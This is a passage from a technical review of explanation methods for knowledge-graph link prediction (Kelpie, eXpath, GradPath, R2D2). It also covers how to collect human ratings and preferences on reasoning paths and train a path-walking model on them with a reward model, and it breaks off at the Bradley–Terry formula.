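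The first row shows that retraining alone lowers the score, so part of every fall is unrelated to the explanation. KGEPrisma did best in the first and third columns. No method had much effect on TransE on FB15k-237, where Wehner found that the model had largely memorised links from an entity to itself. On Kinship, TransE relied on inverse relations, predicting one person's relation to another from the relation in the opposite direction. Kelpie found these facts, but KGEPrisma often missed them and offered other paths that Wehner calls plausible but that did not reflect how TransE made its predictions. ConvE still ranked at least half of the correct answers first without the facts that KGEPrisma cited, and Wehner could not explain why.

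For the MRR to round to 0.00, correct answers that used to rank first must typically have fallen to about 200th place or lower. Either KGEPrisma found exactly the right facts or it deleted a great many. Wehner deletes every triple that supports the selected clause, while the random comparison removes only a short path, and the results don't show how many facts each method deleted.

*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should always report an explanation's length alongside its effect. If deleting one fact moves an answer from 1st to 16th place and deleting two facts moves it to 31st, neither explanation is simply better. By this standard, Wehner's figures are not enough to conclude that KGEPrisma outperforms competing methods.

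### Kelpie and eXpath

Kelpie looks for a small set of facts about the head entity, at most four, on which the prediction depends. To test a set, it copies the entity without those facts and retrains only the copy's vector. If the answer ranks much lower for the copy of Hungary, Kelpie classes the removed facts as necessary. It can also test whether facts are sufficient by adding them to other entities. If Japan received Hungary's link to Central Europe and the model then placed Japan in Europe, that link would be close to sufficient.

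This search takes time, which matters if a judge is waiting for the explanations. Kelpie needed between 520 and 1,879 seconds for 40 explanations on Kinship, depending on the embedding model, while KGEPrisma needed between 5 and 12. Wehner's summary describes KGEPrisma as 10 to 200 times faster than competing methods, but Data Poisoning, a method that picks facts by how strongly they affect the score, was slightly faster than KGEPrisma for all three models.

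Lonardi and colleagues applied the removal test to 50 predictions by ComplEx, another embedding model, on FB15k-237. ComplEx had ranked the correct answer first in all 50. After they deleted the facts Kelpie cited, an average of 3.9 per prediction, the correct answer still ranked first in 72% of cases. For methods that cite a single fact, including a one-fact version of Kelpie, it still ranked first in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the method.

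These explanations may have missed the facts that mattered, but several facts may also have supported each prediction. Suppose a model relies on a triple about pepper to place Hungary in Europe. If a developer deletes that triple and retrains, the new model can learn the path through Central Europe and give the same answer. The pepper explanation then fails the removal test even though it was faithful to the original model. The test always examines a retrained model, which has many other facts to learn from in a dense graph.

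*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) explains a model's prediction by citing facts from the graph. It starts from the paths of up to three links between the head and the answer, reduces each path to its sequence of relations, and discards sequences whose relations don't affect the model's score. It turns the rest into rules and keeps the rules that hold often enough in the graph. It also looks for simpler rules about properties, for example that anime films are in Japanese. It then cites the facts that occur in the most and strongest rules, and shows the paths as the reason for choosing them.

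Sun and colleagues limited all methods to the same maximum number of deleted facts and tested them on 100 predictions for each combination of three embedding models and four graphs. Deleting one fact reduced MRR by an average of 49.4% when eXpath chose the fact and 49.2% when its closest rival, KGEAttack, did. With up to four deletions, the average reduction was 66.3% for eXpath and 59.0% for Kelpie. With the four-fact limit, eXpath reduced MRR much less on FB15k-237 (26% to 45%), which has about 19 training facts per entity, than on WN18RR (89% to 95%), which has about two. This difference would be expected if predictions in dense graphs are supported by more than one set of facts.

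The test covers only the facts that eXpath cites. It doesn't show that the model used the whole path that eXpath displays beside them, even though a judge would assess that path.

### Explanations that people prefer

Di Mauro and colleagues based GradPath on interviews with five people. The interviewees kept looking for a path between the two entities in the prediction, and they found two or three facts helpful but more than ten confusing. GradPath therefore searches for paths and uses the records from Gradient Rollback to estimate how the model would have scored the prediction without each path. It favours paths whose absence would lower the score and in which each fact makes the next more likely.

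In two tests, people used the explanations to judge whether predictions were correct. On a small family dataset, 23 colleagues were right 83% of the time with GradPath and 35% with Gradient Rollback. On CoDEx, a graph drawn from Wikidata and Wikipedia, 105 lay testers were right 58.0% of the time with GradPath and 44.7% with Gradient Rollback. "Not sure" counted as a wrong answer, and testers often skipped a prediction when its explanation made no sense to them, so the 35% doesn't mean that Gradient Rollback misled people.

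This useful test measures whether the path helps the reader. But true facts about Pierre will help anyone work out that Angela is Marco's sister, even if the model never used them. Di Mauro and colleagues acknowledge that GradPath's explanations may be less faithful in exchange for being more plausible, partly because the error limits proved for Gradient Rollback don't apply to whole paths.

KGExplainer builds a subgraph outwards from the head entity until it reaches the answer. At each step, it removes the neighbouring entities one at a time, partly retrains the vectors and keeps the neighbours whose removal changes the score most. In a survey, Ma and colleagues showed people four explanations for each of 20 predictions from a graph of family relations, without naming the methods, and asked which best explained why the model had made the prediction. People chose KGExplainer's explanation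 in 65 of 78 responses (83.3%), compared with about 20 expected from random choice.

The respondents could not see inside the model, so they could not know why it had made the prediction and could only pick the explanation that appealed to them most. Ma and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by training a second network to imitate the embedding model and giving it only the subgraph. On FB15k-237, this network recovered more than 91% of the top-ranked predictions. On the family graph, the source of the survey questions, it recovered only about a third. The rival methods did worse there, but an 83% vote is weak evidence of how much of a prediction an explanation accounts for.

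Wehner also mixes the two standards in one example. DistMult predicted that an actor's net worth is measured in US dollars. KGEPrisma's explanation was the dollar budgets of the actor's films, while the AnyBURL explainer's was an award nomination shared with another actor. Wehner calls the second explanation irrelevant and finds this consistent with the AnyBURL explainer's lower faithfulness scores, but DistMult may have relied on the nomination even if it is irrelevant.

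### When feedback reaches only the explanation

Suppose that an embedding model places Israel in Africa because Israel buys pepper there, and that an explainer cites the border with Egypt instead. The judge objects that neighbouring countries can be in different continents. The developer now has two obvious ways to respond:

- **Change the explainer.** The developer bars it from citing borders. The next explanation may look better, but the embedding model's vectors and scores are the same as before, so it still places Israel in Africa.
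- **Change the training data.** The developer deletes the border with Egypt and retrains the embedding model. The pepper pattern is still in the data, so the answer probably stays the same, and the graph has lost a true fact.

The first response can leave the developer worse off than having no feedback, because later judges will see a more sensible explanation and have less reason to suspect the model. The judge's objection was correct in both cases, but the prediction did not depend on what the judge objected to. If the explainer had cited the pepper, the developer could have removed that relation or penalised its use in training.

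Wehner presents KGEPrisma as groundwork for feedback, but the thesis uses people's preferences to train a different model, one that walks the graph and so doesn't need a separate explainer.

### Whether a walked path explains itself

Wehner holds that interpretable models give "inherently faithful" explanations because their logic is explicit. This is nearly true of AnyBURL, where the best rule alone sets a candidate's score. A developer who deletes that rule knows that the candidate's score will drop to the confidence of its next-best rule.

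The path produced by a model such as MINERVA accurately records the route it took, but not the network's reasons for taking it. At Hungary, the model might follow the link to Central Europe because it has learned that regions lead to continents, or because it has learned to head for entities with many links. A judge would see the same path in both cases and approve it. The difference would appear only with a country whose region has few links.

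The displayed path may also be one of several leading to the same answer. If the walker can reach Europe either through the region or through pepper, and the judge sees only the more probable path, the other goes unchecked. A developer can test for this without retraining by blocking a link on the displayed path and running the same walker again. If it still reaches Europe, the judge should see the second path too.

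### What knowledge engineers ask for

For *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl interviewed 13 people who build or study knowledge graphs. Ten wanted explanations to help them understand a model's output, and five wanted them to help find and fix errors. Hardly any used published explanation methods in their daily work.

The researchers also showed participants example explanations from the literature for several tasks, including link prediction. Only 5 of the 28 responses were positive, and nearly half were negative. The most common complaint was that the explanations were not informative enough. Only two people commented on link prediction. Both rejected the training triples that Kelpie cited. One accepted a reasoning path, and the other found it reasonable but not fully trustworthy. Two people are too few to show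 which form of explanation is better, but their reaction matches what Di Mauro and colleagues heard in interviews. Participants also doubted that a model could supply a reliable path for every prediction.

Eleven of the 13 people preferred explanations in ordinary language, alone or with a diagram or rule. Some found logical rules useful but too complex for people without technical training. Four asked for the context of a result, such as the triples from which the model derived it. Four wanted a confidence level for both the answer and the explanation, with "I don't know" as a possible answer. A developer could print the result of the removal test beside an explanation made after the fact, to show the judge how far the answer fell without the cited facts.

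Four participants also wanted to reply to the explanations. They described a system in which people say why an explanation is right or wrong, or supply a better one, and the model learns from this feedback. One wanted to "keep asking for more depth" over several rounds.

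## What to ask people and how to collect their answers

Some of the knowledge engineers interviewed wanted to tell a model why its explanation was wrong, and some wanted to give it a better one. The two kinds of reply require different knowledge and give the developer different information, so the developer should choose the form of the question before collecting answers.

### Five ways to correct a model about Poland

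Wehner compares five forms of feedback a person could give to correct the same mistake, in which a link predictor answers the query (Poland, locatedIn, ?) with "Asia".

| Form | What the person supplies | What the person has to know | How far one answer reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected example | Poland is in Europe, because it is in Central Europe | The right answer and a path in the graph that supports it | One fact and one path |
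| Rejected example | Poland is not in Asia, and the model's path is irrelevant | That the answer and the path are wrong | One wrong answer |
| Rule | Whatever is in a region is in that region's continent | The subject, the exceptions and the graph's relations | Every country with a region in the graph |
| Rating | 1 out of 10 for the Asian answer, 10 out of 10 for the European one | How plausible each answer and path are | One answer, on a scale shared with all the others |
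| Preference | The European answer and path are better than the Asian ones | Which of the two is better | One pair |

A corrected example is the most precise kind of feedback. It adds a missing fact to the training data and gives the model a path to imitate. But the person has to find that path, and the number of possible paths grows steeply when entities have many links. Wehner expects a complex task to need hundreds or thousands of such examples. People also tend to correct what they know best, so a specialist on Europe may correct the model's mistakes about Poland but not those about Africa.

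Rejecting an example takes less work than correcting it, but a rejection doesn't show which other continent is correct. In Wehner's account, both kinds of feedback begin when somebody notices a wrong answer. If a model places Poland in Europe because of its pepper imports, the answer is right, so nobody has a reason to step in. If a judge rejected that prediction as a whole, the developer might record that Poland is not in Europe. A rejection helps against spurious paths only if it applies to the path and not to the answer.

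A rule applies to more cases than any other kind of feedback, so a mistake in it also affects more cases. For example, if the graph places Egypt in the Middle East and the Middle East in Asia, the rule about regions wrongly places Egypt in Asia. A person who wrote that rule to correct an error about Poland may never have thought of Egypt. The graph may also lack the relation that a rule needs, as in the family tree that recorded parents but not fathers.

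People who give ratings or preferences only judge paths the model offers, which is easier than constructing a good path themselves. Ratings are hard to compare when people use the scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 5. Preferences avoid that problem but don't show whether the better path is any good, because a judge who must choose between two spurious paths will still pick one.

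People can also answer Wehner's example of a preference without reading either path. The options are Europe, reached through Central Europe, and Asia, supported by the facts that Poland borders Germany and Germany borders Austria. Anyone who knows where Poland is can choose correctly, which encourages belief bias. A model that walks the graph could not produce the second option, because that path ends in Austria. Comparing the path through Central Europe with the pepper path would be more informative, because both end at Europe.

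### Risk ratings based on argument

Wehner rates each form of feedback for four risks. In objective misalignment, the feedback doesn't capture what the person wanted. In human bias, the model picks up people's prejudices or gaps in knowledge. Poor input quality is a risk because careless or mistaken answers can damage the model. In feedback loops, early errors steer later training and grow with each round.

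| Form | Objective misalignment | Human bias | Quality of input | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected example | Low | High | High | High |
| Rejected example | High | High | High | High |
| Rule | Low | High | High | Low |
| Rating | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Preference | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are Wehner's reasoned opinions. Wehner did not collect the five kinds of feedback and compare the resulting models. The ratings are also not entirely consistent, since the table in the thesis lists the misalignment risk of rules as low and the chapter's summary lists it as medium.

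Some of the differences have little to do with the form of the answer. Wehner rates preferences as low in bias partly because a program picks the pairs, which stops people from concentrating on their favourite topics. A program could also pick the queries for which people supply corrected examples, which would remove one of the reasons for rating corrected examples "high" in bias and preferences "low".

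A mistaken rating or preference should do little harm if it is a random slip, because correct answers elsewhere outweigh it. This does not hold for errors that most people share, such as belief bias.

### Whether preferences scale better than ratings

Wehner chose preferences, mainly for scale and ease of use, although ratings have the lowest risk in every column. The thesis argues that preferences collect feedback on two predictions at a time and ratings on one. Scale was a natural concern because the factory experts who tried an earlier system had complained that each correction affected at most two nodes.

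This argument fails because comparing two paths yields less information than rating each one. Ten ratings are enough to put ten paths in order, apart from ties. Ordering them by comparison can take 22 answers, even with the best choice from the 45 possible pairs. Wehner acknowledges that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of predictions, and proposes showing people only the pairs the model is most uncertain about. A developer could select paths for rating in the same way.

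The case for ease of use is stronger. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and the others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the numbers into orderings. The table gives the share of wrong orderings and the median time for the whole task. Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks the error is the share of answers on which people disagreed.

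| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
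| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing two items was more accurate and quicker in all seven tasks. The times probably exaggerate the difference in speed, because each comparison covered two items, so people who compared likely gave fewer answers. Judging paths is probably most like judging taglines or search results, where comparing raised agreement by only two and five percentage points.

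Shah and colleagues also worked out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for their giving less information than ratings. Suppose people give *n* ratings spread evenly over *d* paths, and each rating has a random error with standard deviation σ. The average squared error of the estimates is then *d*σ²/*n*. With 10 paths, 100 ratings and a σ of 2 points, this is 0.4, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.6 points. As answers accumulate, the error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate as the error from ratings, so the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They advise collecting a few answers of both kinds on items with known values, measuring the noise, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough.

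Shah's participants each used only one format, but Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people use both. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once in pairs with a tie option. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements, which had been 612 comparisons and 50 ratings per expert for each quality.

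Comparisons alone could not place the paintings on a meaningful scale, so Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and ordered the rest by comparison. The same problem is more serious with reasoning paths, because a developer needs to know whether even the best available path is acceptable. Preferences are a sensible way to reduce noise, but they should be combined with some absolute judgements.

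### Preferences that go round in a circle

Wehner rates preferences "medium" for misalignment because they can form a cycle, in which people prefer path A to path B, B to C, and C to A. One person can produce a cycle by changing criteria between pairs, for example by choosing the shorter path first, then the more certain one, then the more familiar one.

A group can also produce a cycle when every member is consistent. Suppose that a model predicts that Klara lives in Munich and offers three paths, one through her employer, one through her child's school and one through her sports club. Three judges rank them as follows:

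- First judge: school, employer, club
- Second judge: employer, club, school
- Third judge: club, school, employer

Two of the three judges prefer the school to the employer, two prefer the employer to the club, and two prefer the club to the school. So the majority has no favourite, even though each judge's preferences are consistent.

Wehner warns that a model can exploit cycles in people's preferences during training and end up with unintended behaviour. Cycles also cause a more direct loss of information. A network that gives each path a single score, as preference-trained models usually do, cannot score A above B, B above C and C above A. When the three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives all three paths the same score, so the network learns nothing about their order.

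Ratings can hide a judge's inconsistency. They cannot form a cycle, as preferences can, because numbers always have an order. But a judge who would give the same path 7 on Monday and 4 on Friday is no more consistent than one whose preferences form a cycle, and the developer will not notice unless the judge rates the path twice. This explains part of the lower risk that Wehner assigns to ratings.

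The developer can easily check for cycles by showing a judge all three pairs from a set of three paths, in a scattered order. If ties are not allowed, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so somebody who answers at random will produce a cycle in about a quarter of the sets. A judge whose rate is close to that is guessing or can't tell the paths apart.

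### Ninety thousand comparisons of everyday paths

The largest collection described here comes from *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (Zhou, Schockaert and Shah, 2019). ConceptNet is a graph of everyday knowledge in which nearly three million links join nearly a million words and phrases. Many of the links are vague or only loosely true, such as one that makes popcorn a requirement for watching a film. Longer paths through such a graph are often nonsense, so the researchers wanted a program that could pick out the good ones.

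They asked people which of two paths was more natural. They avoided ratings because people have different thresholds for calling a path natural, and a person's threshold can drift. For example, someone who has just read many nonsensical paths in a row may start to accept paths they would have rejected earlier. Such a shift should not change which of two paths they prefer.

Zhou and colleagues left "natural" undefined. They thought ordinary people would understand the word more easily than "semantic coherence" or "predictive value", and they did not want to steer anyone towards particular features.

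The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk. Each questionnaire had 60 genuine pairs of paths and 13 checks, which paired an obviously good path with a random string of words and relations. One good path linked email to communication and communication to the telephone. One bad path ran from "beautiful" through "other" and "them" to "rug". The researchers kept a questionnaire only if all 13 checks were right, which would happen by guessing about once in 8,000 attempts. About 1,500 questionnaires passed, giving around 90,000 judgements.

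The researchers gave most pairs to only one person so that their budget covered as many different paths as possible. To measure agreement, they also gave 59 pairs to 16 people each.

| How the 16 people split | Number of pairs | Pairs where the network chose the majority's path |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 8 | 7 | No majority |
| 9 to 7 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 to 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 11 to 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 to 4 | 11 | 7 |
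| 13 to 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 to 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 to 0 | 2 | 2 |

The splits suggest that agreement among the 16 people was not high, although Zhou and colleagues describe it that way. Two of them picked at random would have agreed on about 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin. A program that always chose the majority's path would have matched 70.1% of the individual answers. That figure is slightly inflated because each answer is compared with a majority it helped decide. If all 16 people had tossed coins, the same calculation would have given about 60%.

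The participants had all passed the checks, so their low agreement does not mean that they were careless. The researchers drew the paths at random, so many pairs contained two equally good or equally bad paths, and the questionnaire had no option for a tie. One pair that split the participants 8 to 8 consisted of a path from "dream" to "population" and a path from "desk" to "science".

### How well a network learned the answers

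The researchers trained a neural network to give each path a naturalness score, so that the path with the higher score would be the one people were more likely to choose. They tested it on paths that it had not seen, in three settings:

- With 100 words related to science, the network trained on 40,000 pairs and predicted 68.2% of the answers on 1,000 new pairs.
- The network trained on science words predicted 65.5% of the answers on 500 pairs of paths between words related to money.
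- With 3,887 common English words, it trained on 20,000 pairs and predicted 67.9% of the answers on another 20,000.

The best of the simple rules that other researchers had used scored a path by how similar in meaning the linked words were, and it correctly predicted between 56% and 58% of answers. The network's figures are the best of at least 25 versions in each setting, which inflates them slightly, but they are close to the 70.1% ceiling. The network had little room left to improve, because it was predicting single answers on which people disagreed.

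When people did agree, the network usually matched their answer. It gave the majority's answer on all 11 pairs where the vote was 14 to 2 or more lopsided, and its confidence rose from about 52% on the closest votes to 90% on the unanimous ones. A developer can therefore train on one noisy answer per pair and still get a network that separates clear cases from doubtful ones.

But the network learned to judge whether a path sounds natural, not whether it is valid. The paths in the study did not answer any query, so their steps had no conclusion to support. One path between "health" and "computer" runs from health to disease to virus to computer. It reads smoothly because "virus" has two meanings, and the path switches from one to the other halfway. The network ranked this path near the top, even though it had a measure of whether neighbouring words use a term in the same sense.

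Naturalness has some connection with sound inference. Zhou and colleagues took 126,600 paths whose two ends also had a direct link, and checked how well the sequence of relations in the path determined the relation in that link. The sequence determined the relation more consistently among paths that the network scored as natural. Filtering by naturalness score could therefore remove obvious nonsense before experts see the paths, but it would not remove the pepper path, which is short and easy to read.

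### Showing evidence on both sides

All five forms of feedback show people only the paths that led to the model's answer. R2D2, a system from Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics*, also shows evidence against it. The system decides whether a given triple is true, in four steps:

1. Two walkers receive the triple, for example (Richard Feynman, nationality, USA), and both start at Feynman.
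2. The first walker looks for a path that supports the triple. It might go from Feynman to Queens, where he lived, and from Queens to the USA.
3. The second looks for a path against the triple. It might go from Feynman to Russian ethnicity, and from there to Tajikistan, a country where Russians live.
4. After three rounds, a neural network called the judge reads all six paths and estimates the probability that the triple is true.

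The judge learns from triples that the developers have marked as true or false. It also scores each path separately. The first walker's reward is this score and the second walker's is its negative, so the first learns to find paths that raise the score and the second learns to find paths that lower it. The trained judge accepted 18.8% more triples when Hildebrandt and colleagues hid the second walker's paths, and 70.2% fewer when they hid the first walker's.

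To find out whether people could use these paths, the researchers invited 109 people to take an online quiz, and 44 took part. Each of the ten rounds showed a statement about an anonymous celebrity, such as "Person 4 has nationality Austrian", along with the six paths written as ordinary sentences in random order. Five of the statements were true. Participants judged whether each statement was true and said how certain they were.

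Participants were right 81.8% of the time, and the majority was right in nine rounds out of ten. The exception was a true statement that the person, Margaret Thatcher, was a Methodist. She belonged to the Church of England later in life, and one of the six sentences mentioned only that church. The judge made the same mistake. Participants were right 89% of the time when they felt rather or absolutely certain, compared with 68.4% when they felt uncertain. These figures imply that they felt certain about roughly two thirds of their answers.

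Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that the paths are informative and that the judge agrees with human intuition. They base this on only ten statements, and several came with a clue that gave away the answer. For example, a nomination for a "Best Male Pop Vocal Performance" award shows that a singer is not a woman. Some people were also identifiable even with their names hidden. Many readers can name the friend of Michael Jackson who acted in *Home Alone*, and then answer from memory.

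The quiz also had no questions about whether individual paths made sense. When the researchers read the paths, some were reasonable, but "quite often" they made no intuitive sense. To support the false claim that Nelson Mandela was an actor, one path went from Mandela to his friend Naomi Campbell, then to Leonardo DiCaprio, whom she had dated. The judge had learned that Campbell and DiCaprio have both acted, but the path did not include this fact, so a reader who didn't know it could not follow the argument. The second steps of many paths were irrelevant, perhaps because the judge ignored them, so the walkers had no incentive to choose them well.

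### Overruling the judge

Users of R2D2 can reject the judge's decision, ask for more paths or add evidence that the walkers missed. *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which the judge wrongly decides that Barack Obama is not American. The user sees that one path relies on a false triple, from an unreliable website, that gives his birthplace as Kenya. After the user enters the correct birthplace, Hawaii, the judge reaches the right decision. The researchers did not test how often such corrections work.

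This kind of correction suits errors in the graph. In the Obama case, birthplace was good evidence of nationality, and only the fact was wrong. In the pepper path, every fact is right, but the model gives too much weight to an irrelevant one. A user can overrule the decision about one country, but the walkers and the judge will treat the next country the same way unless the developer also trains them on the objection.

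### Measuring whether an explanation helps

*A Human-Centric Evaluation Platform for Explainable Knowledge Graph Completion* (Xu, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web tool for collecting people's reactions to explanations. A researcher uploads predictions with the triples that explain them and marks which predictions are correct. Testers see each explanation as a table and as a diagram. They tick the triples they find helpful and rate the prediction's correctness from 1 to 5.

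The platform reports the number of triples testers marked as helpful, the accuracy of their verdicts, their confidence and the time they took. Xu et al. used it for the test in which 23 colleagues judged predictions about a family far more accurately with paths than with lists of influential triples. The other three measures also favoured the paths. For example, testers marked an average of 1.64 triples as helpful in the paths and 0.55 in the lists.

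Each measure is useful when people's answers will later train a model. Ticks on single triples can show which step in a path is wrong, while a verdict on the whole path cannot. The results of the R2D2 quiz suggest that confidence indicates which answers to check again. A very short response time may mean that the tester did not read the path. Accuracy needs more caution, because a path can help people judge an answer even if the model did not use that path.

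Xu and colleagues also recommend that about half of the predictions in such a test be wrong, so that nobody can do well by approving everything. The predictions should differ from one another, because people carry over what they remember from one to the next. Sessions should last no more than about an hour and include a few easy items to check that people are paying attention. In their own test, each person saw 14 predictions, and the first two were practice.

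### A procedure for collecting judgements

The procedure below draws on these studies. Some evidence supports its parts, but the combination is new, so a developer should run a small batch first and then talk to the judges.

1. **Choose pairs of paths that end on the same answer.** Let a program pick them, so that judges cannot keep to their favourite topics. Make sure that the pairs form a connected network. If nobody ever compares a path from one group with a path from another, the comparisons cannot place both groups on one scale, as Shah and colleagues point out.

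2. **Turn every link into a readable sentence.** One of R2D2's paths ends with a link from "lawyer" to "barrister" called "specializationOf", followed backwards. "A barrister is a kind of lawyer" is much clearer. Somebody who knows the graph should check the sentences, because automatic wording can mislead. The R2D2 quiz told participants that a television series had been nominated for a best actress award. Wehner also lists misleading relation names among the reasons why people may prefer a flawed path.

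3. **Cover the answer and ask about each path separately.** The three replies in the draft instruction on validity supply the absolute judgements that preferences lack.

4. **Ask which path gives better support, and allow for ties.** Wehner's interface shows two paths with their answers, and the judge presses 1, 2 or, for neither, 0. This is quick, but the 0 covers two good paths, two bad paths and a judge who doesn't know. Offer "equally good", "neither supports the answer" and "I can't tell" as separate options. A developer will want to encourage both paths in the first case and discourage both in the second.

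5. **Uncover the answer and ask whether it is right.** Lock the earlier replies first.

6. **Shuffle the pairs separately for each judge and swap left and right at random.** Xu and colleagues gave all testers the same shuffled order, which is fair when the aim is to compare two methods. For training data, it would mean that the same pairs always came last, when everybody was tired.

7. **Repeat some pairs and include some with known answers.** One pair in ten could return later in the session with its sides swapped. The known pairs should include a spurious path to a true answer, because the random strings in the ConceptNet questionnaire catch only people who aren't reading.

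8. **Send a share of the pairs to several judges and keep every reply.** For each one, store the judge, the position in the session, the side on which each path appeared, the time, the confidence and the one-sentence reason.

The repeated pairs are for measuring consistency, and the developer should be slow to dismiss judges because of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each person's answers vary within a theme, in a dataset called PluriHarms, with how much random answers would vary. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements.) Most people were more consistent than chance, and inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear split between reliable and unreliable groups. Any cut-off between good and bad judges would therefore be arbitrary, and it may be better to give less weight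 to answers that a judge changed when shown the same pair again.

Suppose five judges assess the path from Israel through neighbouring Lebanon to Asia. Three choose "probably, with exceptions" and two choose "the facts don't bear on it". A majority vote would keep only the first reply. The written reasons may show that the two dissenters rejected the path because neighbouring countries can lie on different continents. In that case, they noticed the same exception as the other three but expected the facts to guarantee the conclusion. A clearer instruction might settle this disagreement, but more judges would not. If the dissenters had instead written that they didn't know where Lebanon was, the developer would need judges who know the region.

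## Training a link predictor on comparisons between paths

After a round of judging, the developer has a list of pairs of paths, each with a judgment such as "the path through Central Europe is better". The list covers only paths that somebody has compared. To change how a model reasons about other paths, Wehner's method, LiEr ("Learning interactively by Explanations to reason"), first trains a reward model, a network that scores any path as the judges would. It then trains a path-walker to look for high-scoring paths. *Aligning Path-based Link Prediction with Human Understanding of Valid Reasoning* (Wehner, Bahr and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, also presents the method. The code is public as *LiEr*, with a warning that it is experimental and not ready for production use.

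### From video clips to reasoning paths

The approach comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, which requires a formula for the reward. Nobody has a good formula for a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. The researchers showed people pairs of clips of the program's attempts, each one or two seconds long, trained a network to predict which clip people would prefer, and used the network's scores as the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Earlier researchers had also trained programs on comparisons, but on much simpler tasks.

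LiEr uses the same formula for preferences, the same kind of ensemble and much the same way of choosing pairs. But people compare complete reasoning paths, from question to answer, instead of clips that each show a fragment of behaviour.

### The graph as a decision process

LiEr takes its path-walker from MINERVA. Both treat a query as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a task in which a program makes one choice after another. It has four parts:

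- The state consists of the current entity and the two known parts of the query. For (Hungary, inContinent, ?), the walk begins in the state (Hungary; Hungary, inContinent).
- The actions are the links that lead out of the current entity, plus one that leaves the walker where it is. From Hungary in the five-triple graph, the walker can go to Central Europe, to Slovenia or, by the pepper link, to Europe, or it can stay.
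- The transition replaces the current entity with the one at the end of the chosen link. The query stays the same, and chance plays no part.
- The reward is a number for each step. MINERVA pays only for ending on the right entity, while in LiEr the reward model supplies the number.

Every walk has the same number of steps, so a walker that reaches Europe early needs the stay action to wait there. Das and colleagues also add the reverse of every link to the graph, which lets the walker undo a wrong step. Wehner's list of actions contains only outgoing links, but some paths in the factory trial run backwards along links, so anyone rebuilding LiEr should add the reverse links too.

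### How the walker picks a link

The network that chooses each step is recurrent, meaning that it carries a running summary of the walk from one step to the next. With *a* for the vector of the last action, *s* for the vector of the state and a semicolon for joining two vectors, step *i* works like this:

hᵢ = LSTM(hᵢ₋₁, [aᵢ₋₁ ; sᵢ])

zᵢ = f(W₂ · f(W₁ · [hᵢ ; sᵢ] + b₁) + b₂)

pᵢ = softmax(Aᵢ · zᵢ)

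The first line updates the summary *h*. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network, and LiEr rescales the numbers inside it at each step to keep training stable. The second line passes the summary and the state through two layers with trainable weights W and b. The function *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The second line's result, *z*, describes the kind of link to look for. In the third line, each row of A is the vector of one available action. Multiplying a row by *z* gives that action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum.

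Suppose the scores at Hungary are 1.0 for the link to Central Europe, 0.2 for Slovenia, 1.5 for pepper and −0.1 for staying. The probabilities are then 0.29, 0.13, 0.48 and 0.10. During training, the walker draws its next step at random from these probabilities, so it sometimes moves to Central Europe even though pepper is more likely.

Wehner describes the walker as always taking the most probable step during testing. This produces one path per query, but both MRR and Wehner's measure of reasoning quality require a ranked list. A reimplementation therefore needs to keep many promising paths at once, using beam search as MINERVA does.

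### Scoring a path

The reward model is a group of networks, called an ensemble. Each network has nearly the same design as the walker's network but outputs a reward for each step instead of probabilities. A path's score is the sum of its step rewards, averaged over the ensemble. Christiano and colleagues used three networks and trained each on its own random sample of the comparisons, so that their rewards would differ where there was little evidence.

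In a three-step walk, for example, the region path might get 0.8 for going to Central Europe, 0.4 for going on to Europe and 0 for waiting there, a total of 1.2. The pepper path might get 0.4 for its one real step and 0 for its two waits, a total of 0.4.

The reward networks receive the current entity, the query and the chosen link, but not the correct answer, although the developer knows it for every training query. They can learn from comparisons that paths through regions are better than paths through pepper. Learning whether Africa is the right answer for Israel is harder, because they have to infer it from the vectors or from earlier comparisons about Israel.

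### The preference formula and its loss

To train the ensemble, LiEr turns the scores of two paths, S₁ and S₂, into a prediction of the judge's choice. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

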